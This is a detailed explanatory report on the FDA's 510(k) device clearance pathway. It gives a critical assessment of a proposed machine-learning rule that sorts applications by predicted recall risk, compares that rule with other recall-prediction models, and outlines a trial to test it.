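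A chain of surgical meshes can rest on little public evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two were on sale before 1976, and the FDA's website had no information on their safety or effectiveness. Six more had no public summary. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details and included no clinical data. The FDA's reviewers may have seen more evidence, but researchers and surgeons cannot check whether they did.

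### The Institute of Medicine's criticism

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, published *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, its review of the first 35 years of the 510(k) process. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the review concluded that substantial equivalence could not guarantee safety and called for replacing the process. The FDA can lawfully clear a device when nobody has shown that either it or its predicate is safe and effective.

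Some researchers who have found problems with predicates still want to keep the 510(k) route. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on Everhart and colleagues' study of predicates, said the route "energizes innovation and competition" but that more guidance from regulators could make patients safer, according to the University of Minnesota.

Workload is a strong practical reason to keep some version of the 510(k) pathway. At the FDA's average hours for fiscal 2025, giving every 510(k) application a full PMA review would take about 4,100 staff-years, twice what the whole device review program used. Any replacement would therefore need a lighter review for most devices.

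The recall studies do not settle the dispute. Nearly nine in ten 510(k) devices have not been recalled, which supports the view that most of them do not need a clinical trial. But recalls provide little evidence about whether a device works, because a maker may never have a reason to recall a product that is harmless but ineffective.

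## A proposed algorithm for sorting 510(k) applications

Zhalechian and colleagues propose estimating each 510(k) device's risk of recall when its application arrives, and using that estimate to decide how much review it gets. The FDA would clear low-risk devices and refuse high-risk ones after a brief check, and would fully review the rest. Applied to past applications, the main version of this rule would have sent about 60% to full review. It would have refused a third of the devices that companies later recalled and about a tenth of the devices that had no recall.

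### Who would do the full review

The paper's "committees" are the FDA's own review teams. These teams evaluate every application, so the paper counts their current workload as 100%. The wording may come from FDA pages such as *Download Product Code Classification Files*, which describes each specialty code as the panel "responsible for reviewing the product".

Deferring an application to a committee therefore means giving it the ordinary 510(k) review, except that the lead reviewer would also see the estimated risk.

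### What the model knows about each device

The sample is the 31,904 class I and class II devices described earlier, cleared from 2008 to 2020. Companies recalled 10.3% of them. The paper calls the recalled devices "unsafe" and the others "safe", so a device counts as "unsafe" even if it was recalled only for a misprinted label.

The model uses 17 predictors, all of them available on the day the application arrives:

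| Group | Predictors |
|---|---|
| The new device | Medical specialty, product code, device class, manufacturer's country, whether it is an implant, whether it supports or sustains life |
| Match with its predicates | Number of predicates, share from other specialties, share with other product codes |
| Age of its predicates | Newest, median and oldest |
| Recalls of its predicates | Number in each of the three recall classes, variance, recency score |

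The variance shows whether the recalls are concentrated in one predicate. If a device has three predicates and one has had six recalls while the others have had none, the variance is 12. If each has had two, the variance is zero. The recency score is the weighted average explained earlier, which is close to 1 when the predicates' recalls are recent.

None of the predictors describes the device's design, materials or test results. The product code is less informative than it could be because Zhalechian and colleagues merged every code that made up less than 5% of its specialty into an "other" group. By their counts, that group contains 57% of orthopedic devices and 76% of cardiovascular ones.

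Recall rates still differ widely between the groups the model can distinguish. These are calculated from the paper's counts:

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Product code JAK (CT scanners) | 288 | 28.5% |
| Supports or sustains life | 925 | 24.0% |
| Radiology | 4,196 | 15.8% |
| US manufacturer | 22,657 | 11.8% |
| All devices | 31,904 | 10.3% |
| Orthopedic | 6,181 | 10.2% |
| Implants | 8,818 | 9.8% |
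| Physical medicine | 568 | 2.3% |
| South Korean manufacturer | 853 | 1.8% |

The difference between countries may have little to do with device quality. The paper suggests that US manufacturers report more faults because they face more factory inspections and different liability rules. If so, a model that uses the manufacturer's country will favor some foreign devices partly because fewer people have looked for their faults.

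### Training and testing the model

The researchers randomly assigned 70% of the devices to a training set and kept the other 9,572 for testing, with the same recall rate in both. They did not split the devices by date because recalls are rare and vary from year to year. The training set therefore included devices newer than some in the test set.

The researchers compared five kinds of model by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen recalled device than to a randomly chosen unrecalled one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. To get the cross-validation score, they split the training set into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and rotated until each part had been used for testing. They repeated the whole process ten times.

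| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (ridge) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression (lasso) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Single decision tree | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.78 | 0.76 |

They chose gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. It had the highest cross-validation score by a small margin, and it can model interactions, such as a predicate's recall mattering more in one specialty than in another.

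Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did equally well on the test set. Several standard fixes didn't improve the results, including adding artificial examples of recalled devices to the training data and trying two other boosting packages. The information in the 17 predictors therefore seems to limit performance, and a more sophisticated algorithm using the same data would probably do little better. The FDA could reasonably choose logistic regression because its reviewers would find it easier to check, but the paper leaves that choice to the agency.

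To check whether the short follow-up of the newest devices had distorted the model, the researchers tried survival models, which account for each device's follow-up time. Their test scores were 0.74 to 0.76. The researchers also trained and tested gradient boosting only on devices with at least nine years of follow-up, and it scored 0.74. Uneven follow-up therefore makes little difference to how well the model ranks devices.

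The model was slightly better at identifying devices with more serious recalls, with an AUC of 0.78 for Class I, 0.76 for Class II and 0.75 for Class III. It did best in toxicology, immunology and anesthesiology and worst in hematology, physical medicine and microbiology.

### Which predictors matter

The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the predictors, to see what drives the estimates. The predicates' recall history was among the strongest predictors. A recalled device's predicates had a combined average of 1.22 Class II recalls, compared with 0.39 for an unrecalled device. The average recency score was 0.26 for recalled devices and 0.11 for unrecalled devices.

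Recent recalls raised the estimate more than old ones. According to the paper, this is because a manufacturer has probably fixed a fault from eight years ago, while a fault from last year may still be there, and the new device may share it.

Devices whose newest predicate had been on the market longer had a lower risk, as Everhart and colleagues also found. In 2018 the FDA proposed steering companies toward newer predicates, then acknowledged that this might not always make devices safer. Its 2023 draft guidance focuses instead on how a predicate has performed, and recommends avoiding one that has had a design-related recall. The model's results fit this guidance better than the 2018 proposal.

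The measures of mismatch between a device and its predicates were not among the top 15 predictors. This is surprising given the failure of DePuy's metal-on-metal hip, which combined features from a long line of older implants. But the measures only record whether the predicates have a different specialty or product code from the device, and two hip implants can share a code yet differ in the feature that later fails.

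As a check, Zhalechian and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the test set. The recency score, the number of Class II recalls, the age of the newest predicate and life-support status all remained statistically significant. Life-support status was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of a recall. The median and oldest predicate ages were not significant, and variable selection had already removed the variance in predicate age, so the case for reviewers to consider those three measures is weaker.

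### Two thresholds and three outcomes

The rule compares a device's estimated risk with a low threshold, ℓ, and a high threshold, h. It recommends accepting the device if the risk is below ℓ and rejecting it if the risk is above h. If the risk is between the two thresholds, the rule defers to the review team without a recommendation.

With two thresholds, the FDA can choose how many devices in the middle of the range to leave to its staff. The model is least able to tell recalled devices from unrecalled ones there, and a single threshold would force a decision on every device, including these.

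The researchers set up an optimization problem to choose ℓ and h. Let R(x) be the share of recalled devices with an estimated risk of x or less, and let U(x) be the corresponding share of unrecalled devices. Let q be the share of all devices that were recalled, about 0.103.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize | λR(ℓ) + (1 − λ)[1 − U(h)] | The weighted sum of two error rates: recalled devices accepted and unrecalled devices rejected |
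| Constraint 1 | 1 − R(h) ≥ r | Reject at least a share r of recalled devices |
| Constraint 2 | U(ℓ) ≥ a | Accept at least a share a of unrecalled devices |
| Constraint 3 | q[R(h) − R(ℓ)] + (1 − q)[U(h) − U(ℓ)] ≤ w | Defer at most a share w of all devices |
| Constraint 4 | 0 ≤ ℓ ≤ h ≤ 1 | The low threshold cannot exceed the high one |

The first two constraints set a minimum performance, and the third caps the workload. Without the first two, and with no tight cap, the best solution would be to defer almost every application, since deferred applications produce no errors.

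The FDA would choose λ, r, a and w. In the main setting, r and a are both 0.3, w is 0.6 and λ is 0.8. Accepting another 1% of the recalled devices therefore counts four times as much as rejecting another 1% of the unrecalled devices. Because unrecalled devices are nearly nine times as common, accepting one device that is later recalled counts as much as wrongly rejecting about 35 unrecalled devices.

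### Finding the thresholds

Without the workload cap, the best ℓ is the lowest value that still accepts 30% of unrecalled devices, and the best h is the highest value that still rejects 30% of recalled ones. These choices are best for any weight λ because both error rates fall as ℓ goes down and h goes up.

If the highest allowed h is below the lowest allowed ℓ, no pair of thresholds can satisfy both requirements. This happens with the model here if the FDA requires it to reject 70% of recalled devices and accept 70% of unrecalled ones.

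If the simple solution defers more devices than the cap allows, the thresholds have to move closer together. Raising ℓ accepts more devices and lowering h rejects more, and now λ does matter. The paper uses a nested search, with one search running inside another:

1. List evenly spaced candidates for ℓ, starting from its lowest allowed value and stopping short of the highest allowed h.
2. For each candidate, look for the h that defers exactly 60% of devices. Try the midpoint of the possible range. If it defers too few, keep the upper half of the range, and if it defers too many, keep the lower half. Repeat until the range is tiny. If no h works, drop the candidate.
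3. Calculate the weighted error for each remaining pair and keep the pair with the lowest.

Suppose ℓ is 0.06 and h can be at most 0.26. The inner search tries 0.16 first. If that defers only 57% of devices, it tries 0.21, and if that defers 63%, it tries 0.185. It continues this way until it settles near 0.177.

The researchers prove that the nested search can get within any chosen margin ε of the best possible result in a number of steps roughly proportional to (1/ε) × log(1/ε). The proof assumes that R, U and the matching h change smoothly as the thresholds move. In real data, R and U rise in small jumps, one device at a time, but with more than 22,000 training devices these jumps should hardly matter.

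On the training set in the main setting, the rule deferred 65.4% of devices when only the two minimum requirements applied, 5.4 percentage points over the cap. To meet the cap, the search lowered h and left ℓ unchanged, which raised the share of unrecalled devices rejected from 3.5% to 8.3%. At a weight of 0.2, this added about 1 point to the weighted error. Raising ℓ enough to meet the cap would probably have accepted another 2 or 3 percent of the recalled devices, which at a weight of 0.8 would have increased the weighted error more.

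The rule therefore met the workload cap entirely by rejecting more devices. On the test set, the rejection rate was 6.3% with a cap of 80% and 12.1% with a cap of 60%.

### Results per 1,000 applications

In the main setting, ℓ is 0.060 and h is 0.177. The paper reports a 40.5% reduction in workload, a 32.9% improvement in the recall rate and a 12.1% rejection rate on the test set. Applied to 1,000 typical devices from the sample, the rule would do roughly this:

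| Recommendation | Estimated risk | Devices | Later recalled | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Below 6.0% | 285 | 9 | 276 |
| Defer to full review | 6.0% to 17.7% | 594 | 60 | 534 |
| Reject | Above 17.7% | 121 | 34 | 87 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 103 | 897 |

The workload figure comes from the middle row, where about 594 of the 1,000 applications would still get a full review and the other 406 count as work saved. The figure leaves out the brief check staff would make before accepting or rejecting a device.

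The recall figure comes from the reject row, which contains 34 of the 103 recalled devices (33%). The evaluation assumes that the FDA would clear all 594 deferred devices, as it actually did, so full review prevents no additional recalls. Zhalechian and colleagues call this assumption conservative because reviewers who knew the estimated risk and had more time might catch some of the 60 recalled devices in that group.

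The accept group looks fairly safe, with a recall rate of about 3%, while the reject group is much riskier than average, at 28%. If the FDA refused 121 devices at random, it would stop only 12 or 13 of the recalled ones, so the model does nearly three times as well as chance. Even so, 72% of the devices in the reject group had no recall.

Two sentences in the paper misstate the rule's error rates, giving 8.9% as the share of accepted devices that will be recalled and 9.7% as the share of rejected devices that will not. The tables in the online appendix show that the rule accepts 8.9% of recalled devices and rejects 9.7% of unrecalled ones. The paper's breakdown of the 12.1% rejection rate into 3.4% correct and 8.7% false rejections confirms this. The correct figures are about 3% of accepted devices recalled and about 72% of rejected devices not recalled, so the accept group is safer than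 the text suggests and the rejections are far less accurate.

The improvement in the recall rate also depends on the denominator. After the rule rejects 34 recalled devices, 69 remain, which is 6.9% of the 1,000 applications, down from 10.3%. The 32.9% figure comes from comparing these two rates. But only 879 devices would reach the market, and 69 is 7.9% of those, so for a hospital choosing among cleared devices, the chance of a recall would fall by about 24%.

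The middle group still needs full review because the model does little to separate the devices in it that were recalled from those that were not. The 60 recalled devices and the 534 unrecalled ones have the same average estimated risk, 10%, which is close to the average for all devices. Their predicates also had similar histories, with an average of 0.44 Class II recalls for the recalled devices and 0.26 for the unrecalled ones. The predicates of the recalled devices that the rule rejected had an average of 2.84, so the rule mostly catches devices whose predicates have been recalled repeatedly.

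### Other settings

The FDA could choose a different balance between workload, rejections and recalls. These results are all for the test set:

| Minimum share of recalled devices rejected | Minimum share of unrecalled devices accepted | Workload cap | Full review | All devices rejected | Recalled devices rejected | Recalled devices accepted without full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 80% | 65.3% | 6.3% | 19.9% | 8.9% |
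| 30% | 30% | 60% | 59.5% | 12.1% | 32.9% | 8.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 39.9% | 31.7% | 58.6% | 8.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 60% | 26.8% | 6.3% | 19.9% | 39.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 34.6% | 18.2% | 42.8% | 22.8% |

The second row shows the main setting. The setting in the third row cuts the workload by 60% and stops more than half of the devices that companies later recalled, but it rejects nearly a third of all applications. The researchers warn that some settings reject an unreasonable number of safe devices. The setting in the fourth row rejects half as many devices as the main setting and saves much more work, but four in ten of the devices later recalled would skip full review.

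The table also shows that the minimum requirements don't always hold for new devices. The setting in the first row was supposed to reject at least 30% of recalled devices. It did so on the training set, which the researchers used to choose the thresholds, but rejected only 19.9% on the test set. In the main setting, the share fell from 41.3% on the training set to 32.9% on the test set. An agency that wanted to be confident of rejecting a certain share of recalled devices would have to set the requirement well above that share.

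The paper also compares its rule with a single threshold that defers no applications. With the same weights and minimum requirements, the single threshold would cut recalls by 90.5% but reject 71.6% of applications, a rate no regulator could accept. A single threshold at 0.177 is a fairer comparison. It would reject the same 121 devices per 1,000 as the paper's rule and accept the other 879, so under the conservative assumption it would prevent as many recalls without any full reviews.

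The case for deferral therefore depends on how much full review adds. The researchers model this with a formula for the chance that staff miss a recalled device in the deferred group:

chance of a miss = 2 × [1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (estimated risk − ℓ)))]

Here k is how much the estimates and extra time help reviewers. If k is zero, they miss every such device, as in the conservative evaluation. If k were 10, they would miss about 54% of recalled devices with an estimated risk of 0.16. Under this formula the two-threshold rule beats any single threshold, and its advantage grows as k rises. This is largely because the formula assumes that reviewers improve, and the researchers describe the analysis as stylized.

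In another check, the researchers accounted for applications missing from the public data by adding artificial "refused" devices equal to 5% of the dataset. They drew these devices from the higher-risk part of the sample and assumed that companies would have recalled all of them. The improvement in the recall rate then fell from 32.9% to between 23.9% and 30.8%, depending on how risky they assumed the refused devices were.

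The paper compares the rule's 12.1% rejection rate with the FDA's usual refusal rate of about 5%. But the sample included only devices that the FDA had cleared, so if the rule ran alongside the current process, many of its rejections would add to the usual refusals.

### The estimated savings

The researchers estimate that the rule would save the health system about $1.7 billion a year in replacement costs:

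1. On the test set, the rule rejected 325 devices that companies later recalled.
2. The recalls of those devices covered about 47.1 million units, according to FDA records.
3. The researchers priced each unit at the average amount that Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, allowed for equipment in the same specialty from 2013 to 2020. This gave a total of $5.5 billion to $5.6 billion, or about $118 per unit.
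4. They scaled the total from the 9,572 test devices to about 3,000 applications a year.

The result is about 1.1% of annual US spending on medical devices ($156 billion, according to the paper). The narrow range in step 3 reflects only how the researchers priced specialties without usable Medicare data, such as radiology, not the uncertainty of the whole estimate.

Four specialties account for about 95% of the savings: orthopedics ($2.3 billion), general hospital equipment ($1.1 billion), anesthesiology ($1.0 billion) and cardiovascular devices ($1.0 billion). The ranking depends on prices and quantities as well as on how many recalls the rule avoids. The rule avoided 51% of recalls in anesthesiology but only 18% in orthopedics.

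The rule avoided no recalls in four specialties, including dental and ear, nose and throat devices. The paper presents this as a sign that the rule works as intended, because three of the four have recall rates below 1%. Those figures appear to be each specialty's share of all recalls. Companies recalled 24 of the 327 ear, nose and throat devices in the full sample, or 7.3%, so there were recalls to avoid in that specialty, and the rule seems to have missed them.

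The estimate leaves out injuries and lawsuits, which could make the true savings larger. It also leaves out the cost of refusing devices that would not have been recalled, about 260 a year if there are 3,000 applications. The paper argues that the harm to patients would be minimal, since the predicate or a similar device usually remains on sale, but it acknowledges that manufacturers would pay for delays and new applications.

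An earlier version of the paper gave higher estimates: a 38.9% improvement in the recall rate, a 43.0% reduction in workload and savings of $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year, according to the Harvard Kennedy School, where one of the researchers teaches. Older news coverage may give these figures.

### How the FDA might use it

The researchers present the rule as a tool for FDA staff, who would still make the final decision. They suggest that a separate oversight group periodically audit approvals, rejections and deferrals, and adjust the thresholds. The FDA could also set different thresholds for each specialty, which might help in those where the model performs poorly.

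Companies might try to game the rule. A company whose predicate has a recent recall could cite an older predicate with a clean record, even if its device is based on the recalled one. The researchers recommend publishing the main risk factors but keeping the exact model and thresholds secret, and retraining the model as applications change. They say retraining may not remove the problem completely.

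They also call for a randomized experiment in which the FDA would assign some applications to the new process and others to the current one. This would most directly test whether the rule saves work without letting more faulty devices through, though the FDA would have to wait several years for most of the recalls to occur.

The paper also allows for a milder use, in which the FDA would treat a high estimate as a reason to look more closely at a device rather than refuse it. This would fit more easily with the law, which does not let reviewers refuse a 510(k) because of a prediction. In the example of 1,000 applications, staff would fully review all 121 high-risk devices and the 594 deferred ones, for a total of 715. The workload would fall by about 28% instead of 40.5%, and the number of recalls prevented would depend on what the reviewers found.

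## How far the algorithm's estimated gains can be trusted

The model that Zhalechian and colleagues built can distinguish riskier devices from safer ones to a useful degree, but their estimates of what the FDA would gain from using it are much less certain. The 32.9% improvement in the recall rate depends on refusing devices, the 40.5% cut in workload depends on those refusals taking almost no staff time, and the $1.7 billion in savings depends on replacing every recalled unit. The FDA would also have to use the model on applications newer than those it was trained on, and the researchers never tested it on such applications alone.

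### Where the fall in recalls comes from

The evaluation assumes that every deferred device reaches the market, as the FDA allowed, so the whole 32.9% improvement comes from the 12.1% of applications that the rule rejects. Rejections can improve this measure but never worsen it. Rejecting every application would improve it by 100%, and rejecting 12.1% at random would improve it by about 12.1%, so the model itself contributes about 21 percentage points. The recall rate among devices that reach the market is a fairer measure. Random rejection would leave that rate unchanged, while the rule lowers it by about 24%.

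The evaluation assumes that the FDA would clear every deferred device, which is conservative, as the researchers argue. However, it is optimistic about accepted devices. Only about 3% of them had a recall, but all of them had been through a full review, and the reviewers' questions may have led companies to fix faults before clearance. The recall rate could be higher if these devices received only a brief check.

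The recall rate among accepted devices would have to rise to about 15% to cancel the gain from the rejections, which seems unlikely for such low-risk devices. But if the FDA reviewed the high-risk devices more closely instead of rejecting them, it could not count on that gain, and even a small rise in recalls among the accepted devices might leave patients worse off.

### Testing on later years

A random split makes the test easier than real use. Suppose the FDA clears three of a company's infusion pumps in 2012, 2014 and 2016, all based on the same predicate, and the company recalls all three in 2018 for the same battery fault. A random split might put the 2012 and 2016 pumps in the training set and the 2014 pump in the test set. The model would then score the 2014 pump after training on data from the 2018 recall, which an FDA reviewer in 2014 could not have had.

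Over time, new types of device appear, companies fix old faults, and the FDA inspects more factories in some years than in others. A model in use would also have to make predictions after such changes with only earlier data to train on, whereas a random split lets it train on examples from every year.

Zhalechian and colleagues decided against splitting the data by date, partly because recall rates vary from year to year and partly because they worried the early years had too few recalls to tune the models reliably. These are fair concerns about tuning, but the FDA would face the same fluctuations if it used the algorithm. The researchers could have tuned the models on data from the earlier years and kept the later years for a single final test.

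Atalay and Yigit-Sert show how much this choice can matter. They trained three models to predict a recall's class from FDA recall records, first with a random split and then with a split by date. For the date split, they trained the models on 43,403 records from before May 2021 and tested them on 10,762 later ones. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed cases against false alarms, and gives each of the three recall classes equal weight.

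| Model | Random split | Later records |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting | 0.856 | 0.358 |
| RecallRisk-BERT, a language model that also predicts the cause | 0.852 | 0.458 |
| PubMedBERT, a language model that predicts only the class | 0.806 | 0.494 |

LightGBM fell from first place to last. Given the mix of classes in the full dataset, a model that labeled every record Class II would score about 0.31, so LightGBM had lost most of its advantage over a crude guess. Atalay and Yigit-Sert suggest that it relied more on recurring product codes and particular wording. They also note that a single recall can produce several records, which a random split may divide between the training and test sets. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of this overlap from the effect of real changes over time.

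The triage model's performance would probably not fall as far. The model predicts something different, and its AUC depends only on how it ranks devices, which may be more stable than macro-F1. However, the triage rule also uses fixed thresholds of 6.0% and 17.7%. If recalls became half as common, the model could still rank devices well while estimating about twice the true risk, and the rule would then reject far too many devices.

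Some detailed findings changed between versions of Zhalechian and colleagues' paper, even though the samples were almost the same. An earlier version listed immunology among the three specialties where the model performed worst, but the latest lists it among the three best. The effect of the predicates' median age also reversed, from raising the estimated risk to lowering it. The two versions measured performance by specialty differently, which may explain part of the change for immunology. Still, the FDA should not set separate thresholds for each specialty on this evidence.

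### Whether the model sees recalls from the future

The predicates' recalls are among the model's strongest predictors, so it matters whether the counts include recalls that came after a device's submission. Zhalechian and colleagues define the count for each recall class as the total number of such recalls among a device's predicates, with no cut-off date. Elsewhere they describe all the predictors as information available at submission. Their recency score also measures time back from the submission date, which suggests that they meant to count only earlier recalls. They may well have applied the cut-off without mentioning it in the definition.

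If the model used predicate recalls that happened after the new device's submission, the results could be badly inflated. In the three-pump example, the 2012 pump might be the predicate for the 2014 one. The 2018 recall would then be both the outcome the model has to predict and an input to that prediction. Anyone with the original data could check this by removing every predicate recall dated after the new device's submission and retraining the model. If the AUC stayed near 0.76, this concern would disappear.

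### Thresholds that miss their targets

The rule is supposed to guarantee a minimum rejection rate for recalled devices, but it usually falls short on new data. The researchers tried 27 combinations of requirements, 24 of which had a solution. In 20 of those 24, the rule rejected a smaller share of recalled devices in the test set than required. For example, it rejected 19.9% when the requirement was 30%, 42.8% when it was 50%, and 63.8% when it was 70%. In the other four, the rule met the requirement, but the workload cap had already made it reject more devices than the requirement called for.

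A likely cause of the ten-percentage-point gap is that the researchers set the thresholds using the model's scores for the devices it was trained on. A model usually separates recalled devices from others better in its training data than in new data. For example, with the low threshold used in the main setting, the rule accepted 5.0% of recalled devices in the training set but 8.9% in the test set. Chance alone cannot explain a gap this large, because the test set contained nearly 1,000 recalled devices and chance would normally move the share by only two or three points.

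The headline result of 32.9% comes from the test set, so this problem does not inflate it. But an agency that relied on the stated minimum would get less protection than it expected. The researchers suggest that an oversight group could adjust the thresholds over time. That would help, but most of the recalls the group would need as evidence would take years to happen. It would be quicker to set the thresholds on devices the model has not seen, then test the thresholds on a third group of devices.

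### The applications nobody can see

The public data leave out refused applications, so the researchers added invented ones to the test. The improvement in the recall rate fell to 30.8% when they copied the invented applications from only the riskiest devices in the sample, and to 23.9% when they copied them from the riskiest 40%.

This check leaves out the most worrying case, in which the model gives a low score to a device that reviewers would have refused. The rule accepts only the 28% of devices with the lowest scores, and every invented refusal came from the 40% with the highest scores. The rule could therefore only reject the invented refusals or defer them to reviewers, and the researchers assumed that reviewers would refuse every deferred one, so none could be accepted.

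A less favorable assumption is that the model would score applications that received NSE decisions much as it scores cleared devices. In fiscal 2024 the FDA issued about 49 NSE decisions for every 1,000 clearances. The rule would accept roughly 14 of those 49 applications, while rejecting 34 cleared devices that companies later recalled. Not all 14 would be dangerous, since some would have failed only because the company sent inadequate data, but the FDA would be clearing devices that had not met the legal test.

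The researchers intend the rule only for applications that have already passed a check of their intended use and technological characteristics, so staff would have stopped some of the 14 before using the rule. The FDA could run the model on applications it has refused and count how many get low scores, which would require no recall data.

### What the workload figure leaves out

Checking intended use and technological characteristics is a large part of a 510(k) review, covering every step before the test data in the FDA's flowchart. If staff have to do this for every application, they can skip only the later steps, and only for the 40.5% of applications that the rule accepts or rejects.

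Zhalechian and colleagues expect the applications the algorithm decides to need a "minimal level of human review", a small fraction of the usual effort, but they count that effort as zero. They also count every application as the same amount of work, though the ones the model classifies easily may be easy for reviewers too. Some rejected companies would appeal, and others would add evidence and file again.

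This example uses invented figures, except for the average of 104 hours per review, to show how much the saving could shrink. Suppose the applications the rule accepts would normally take 70 hours each and the rest about 118. A brief check takes 10 hours, and half of the rejected companies resubmit once and get a full review. For 1,000 applications, the FDA would save about 23,000 of 104,000 hours, or 22% instead of 40.5%. If staff also had to defend each rejection in an appeal, the saving would be smaller.

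### Why the savings estimate is the weakest

The researchers estimated the cost of recalls as if every recalled unit had to be replaced with a new one. But a recall can be a minor correction, such as a new label, which may cost close to nothing per unit. The FDA's records describe what each company did, so the researchers could have at least roughly separated removals from corrections.

The prices are also a poor match for many of the devices. They come from Medicare claims for equipment and supplies such as wheelchairs, oxygen equipment and wound dressings. The researchers matched the claims to specialties by keyword. The keywords for cardiovascular devices were "defibrillator" and "pneumatic compression device", so a simple catheter would get the average price of those products. The 44 cardiovascular devices whose recalls the rule avoided had an average of about 8,800 recalled units each,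 at an implied price of nearly $2,500 a unit.

The estimate leaves out the costs of injuries and lawsuits. The researchers defend it by citing settlements of $121 million over pelvic mesh and $26 million over a bone graft product. The estimate could therefore overstate replacement costs and still understate the total benefit of avoiding a dangerous recall. But nobody knows whether the omitted costs outweigh the overpriced corrections, so the omissions do not show that the estimate is conservative overall.

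Another figure in the paper suggests that the estimate is too high. If avoiding about a third of recalls saves $1.7 billion a year, replacing all recalled 510(k) devices would cost roughly $5 billion a year. But Zhalechian and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that recalls, warning letters, lawsuits and similar events together cost the industry $2 billion to $5 billion a year, and replacing 510(k) devices is only part of that total. The comparison is rough, because the recalls avoided may be more expensive than average, but it is a reason not to use the $1.7 billion in a budget.

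### How companies might respond

All the estimates assume that companies would keep submitting the same kinds of applications. The researchers acknowledge that the rule could deter some risky devices or attract more low-risk ones, and that either change would bias their projections. Deterring risky devices would be a benefit, but the model could be much more or less accurate on the remaining applications.

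More troublingly, companies might become slower to recall their products. Many companies use their own older devices as predicates. If recalling an older device raised the score of a company's next product, the company would have a new reason to delay the recall or to describe the problem as too minor to count. Since companies start nearly all recalls themselves, the rule could make the recall data it depends on less reliable. The score would also penalize companies that look carefully for faults.

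Retraining the model, which the researchers recommend, would address only some of these changes. If the FDA rejected devices with high risk scores, it would never learn which of them would have been safe. For example, if the model wrongly gave high scores to a certain type of scanner, no new scanners of that type would reach the market, and the FDA would have no data from them to correct the error. The FDA could avoid this by giving some high-scoring applications a full review and clearing the ones that passed.

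### Other models that predict recalls

Several other research groups have built recall models, but only some of these models could help with a decision made at submission. DeepPredicate, which Yi Zhu and colleagues present in *A Deep Learning Approach for Predicting FDA's 510(k) Medical Device Recalls*, is the closest to the triage model. It predicts a device's first Class I or Class II recall, using data on 45,398 devices cleared between 2003 and 2020.

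DeepPredicate uses data from further back in a device's chain of predicates than the triage model does. According to the patent examiner's summary in Prosecution Insights' *Using Predicate Device Networks to Predict Medical Device Recalls*, one part of the system examines devices one link away from the new device in the predicate network, and another examines devices two links away. The system does this for several points in time and combines the results to estimate the probability of a recall within a set period. It could therefore detect that a predicate's own predicate had started to have recalls, which the triage model's 17 predictors would not capture.

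Semenov, in *Researchers Use AI to Better Predict Medical Device Recalls*, reports that DeepPredicate improved accuracy by 6.56 percentage points over traditional models, with estimated savings of $328 million a year. Those savings would come from responding earlier to recalls that the model predicts correctly, so they are not a second estimate of what the triage rule would save. The accuracy gain is more relevant. Zhalechian and colleagues gained almost nothing from using more sophisticated algorithms on the same predictors, while DeepPredicate seems to have gained from adding information about the network.

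Most of DeepPredicate's inputs exist when an application arrives. For triage, the FDA would have to use only time points up to the submission date and build the network without later devices that cite the new one. A score updated after clearance could still help the FDA decide which marketed devices to watch.

*PROACTIVE-AI* scores AI-enabled devices at the time of clearance and also aims to guide monitoring after sale. It builds on data Lee and colleagues collected on 950 devices. Its most influential predictor was the number of patients in clinical trials, which the FDA would know from the application. But companies had recalled only 60 of the 950 devices, so the model had few recalls to learn from.

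The other two models depend on information that does not exist at submission. Slivinskis, Maluli and Broder (2024), in *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall*, tested whether public data could give early warning of recalls. According to Atalay and Yigit-Sert, who consider its small sample a limitation, their model uses signals from Google searches and medical publications to predict recalls up to a year ahead. A device that has never been sold will usually have few such signals.

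RecallRisk-BERT uses the company's description of the fault, so it can work only after a recall has begun. Atalay and Yigit-Sert designed it to sort recall reports and state that it does not predict whether a device will be recalled.

| Model | What it predicts | Main inputs | Do the inputs exist at submission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhalechian and colleagues | Any recall | Device type, maker's country, predicates and their recalls | Yes, if the recall counts stop at that date |
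| DeepPredicate | First Class I or II recall | Device traits and the network of predicates over time | Mostly, with the same condition |
| *PROACTIVE-AI* | Recall of an AI-enabled device | Device and company traits, including trial size | Probably most of them |
| Slivinskis and colleagues | Recall within the next year | Online searches and publications | No |
| RecallRisk-BERT | Class and cause of an existing recall | Description of the fault and the product | No |

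The published scores can't be used to rank these models, because the models predict different things in different samples. For their own task, Atalay and Yigit-Sert recommend a more useful comparison, which is how many Class I recalls each model identifies for the same amount of review work. For 510(k) triage, researchers could take the 500 applications that each model scores highest and count how many are for devices that later have a Class I recall.

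### What a convincing trial would look like

Researchers could start testing the model on newer devices without the FDA's help. Zhalechian and colleagues trained it on applications from 2008 to 2020, so researchers could test it on devices submitted in 2021 and 2022. They would keep the model and its thresholds fixed, score each device using only what was known on its submission date, and compare the scores with recalls through the end of 2026. By then, at least four years will have passed since each submission. In the original data, about 72% of recalls came within four years, so most recalls of the newer devices would already have happened.

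If the model passed, the FDA could score each new application on the day it arrived and store the score without showing it to reviewers. Within about a year, the agency could check how many refused or withdrawn applications had low scores, and whether low-scoring applications took fewer hours to review. It could also check whether high scores matched the problems reviewers found on their own. If they did, showing reviewers the scores would add little. Recalls would take longer to appear, but scoring applications this way would put no patient or company at risk in the meantime.

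The third stage would test whether acting on the scores helps. The FDA could randomly choose half of the high-scoring applications for extra review, before the reviewer sends the company any questions. A specialist might look up the predicate's recalls and ask how the company fixed each fault. The other half would get the ordinary full review, so no application would receive less scrutiny than it does today. The FDA would need to assign related devices from one company to the same group, because a single fault could affect all of them.

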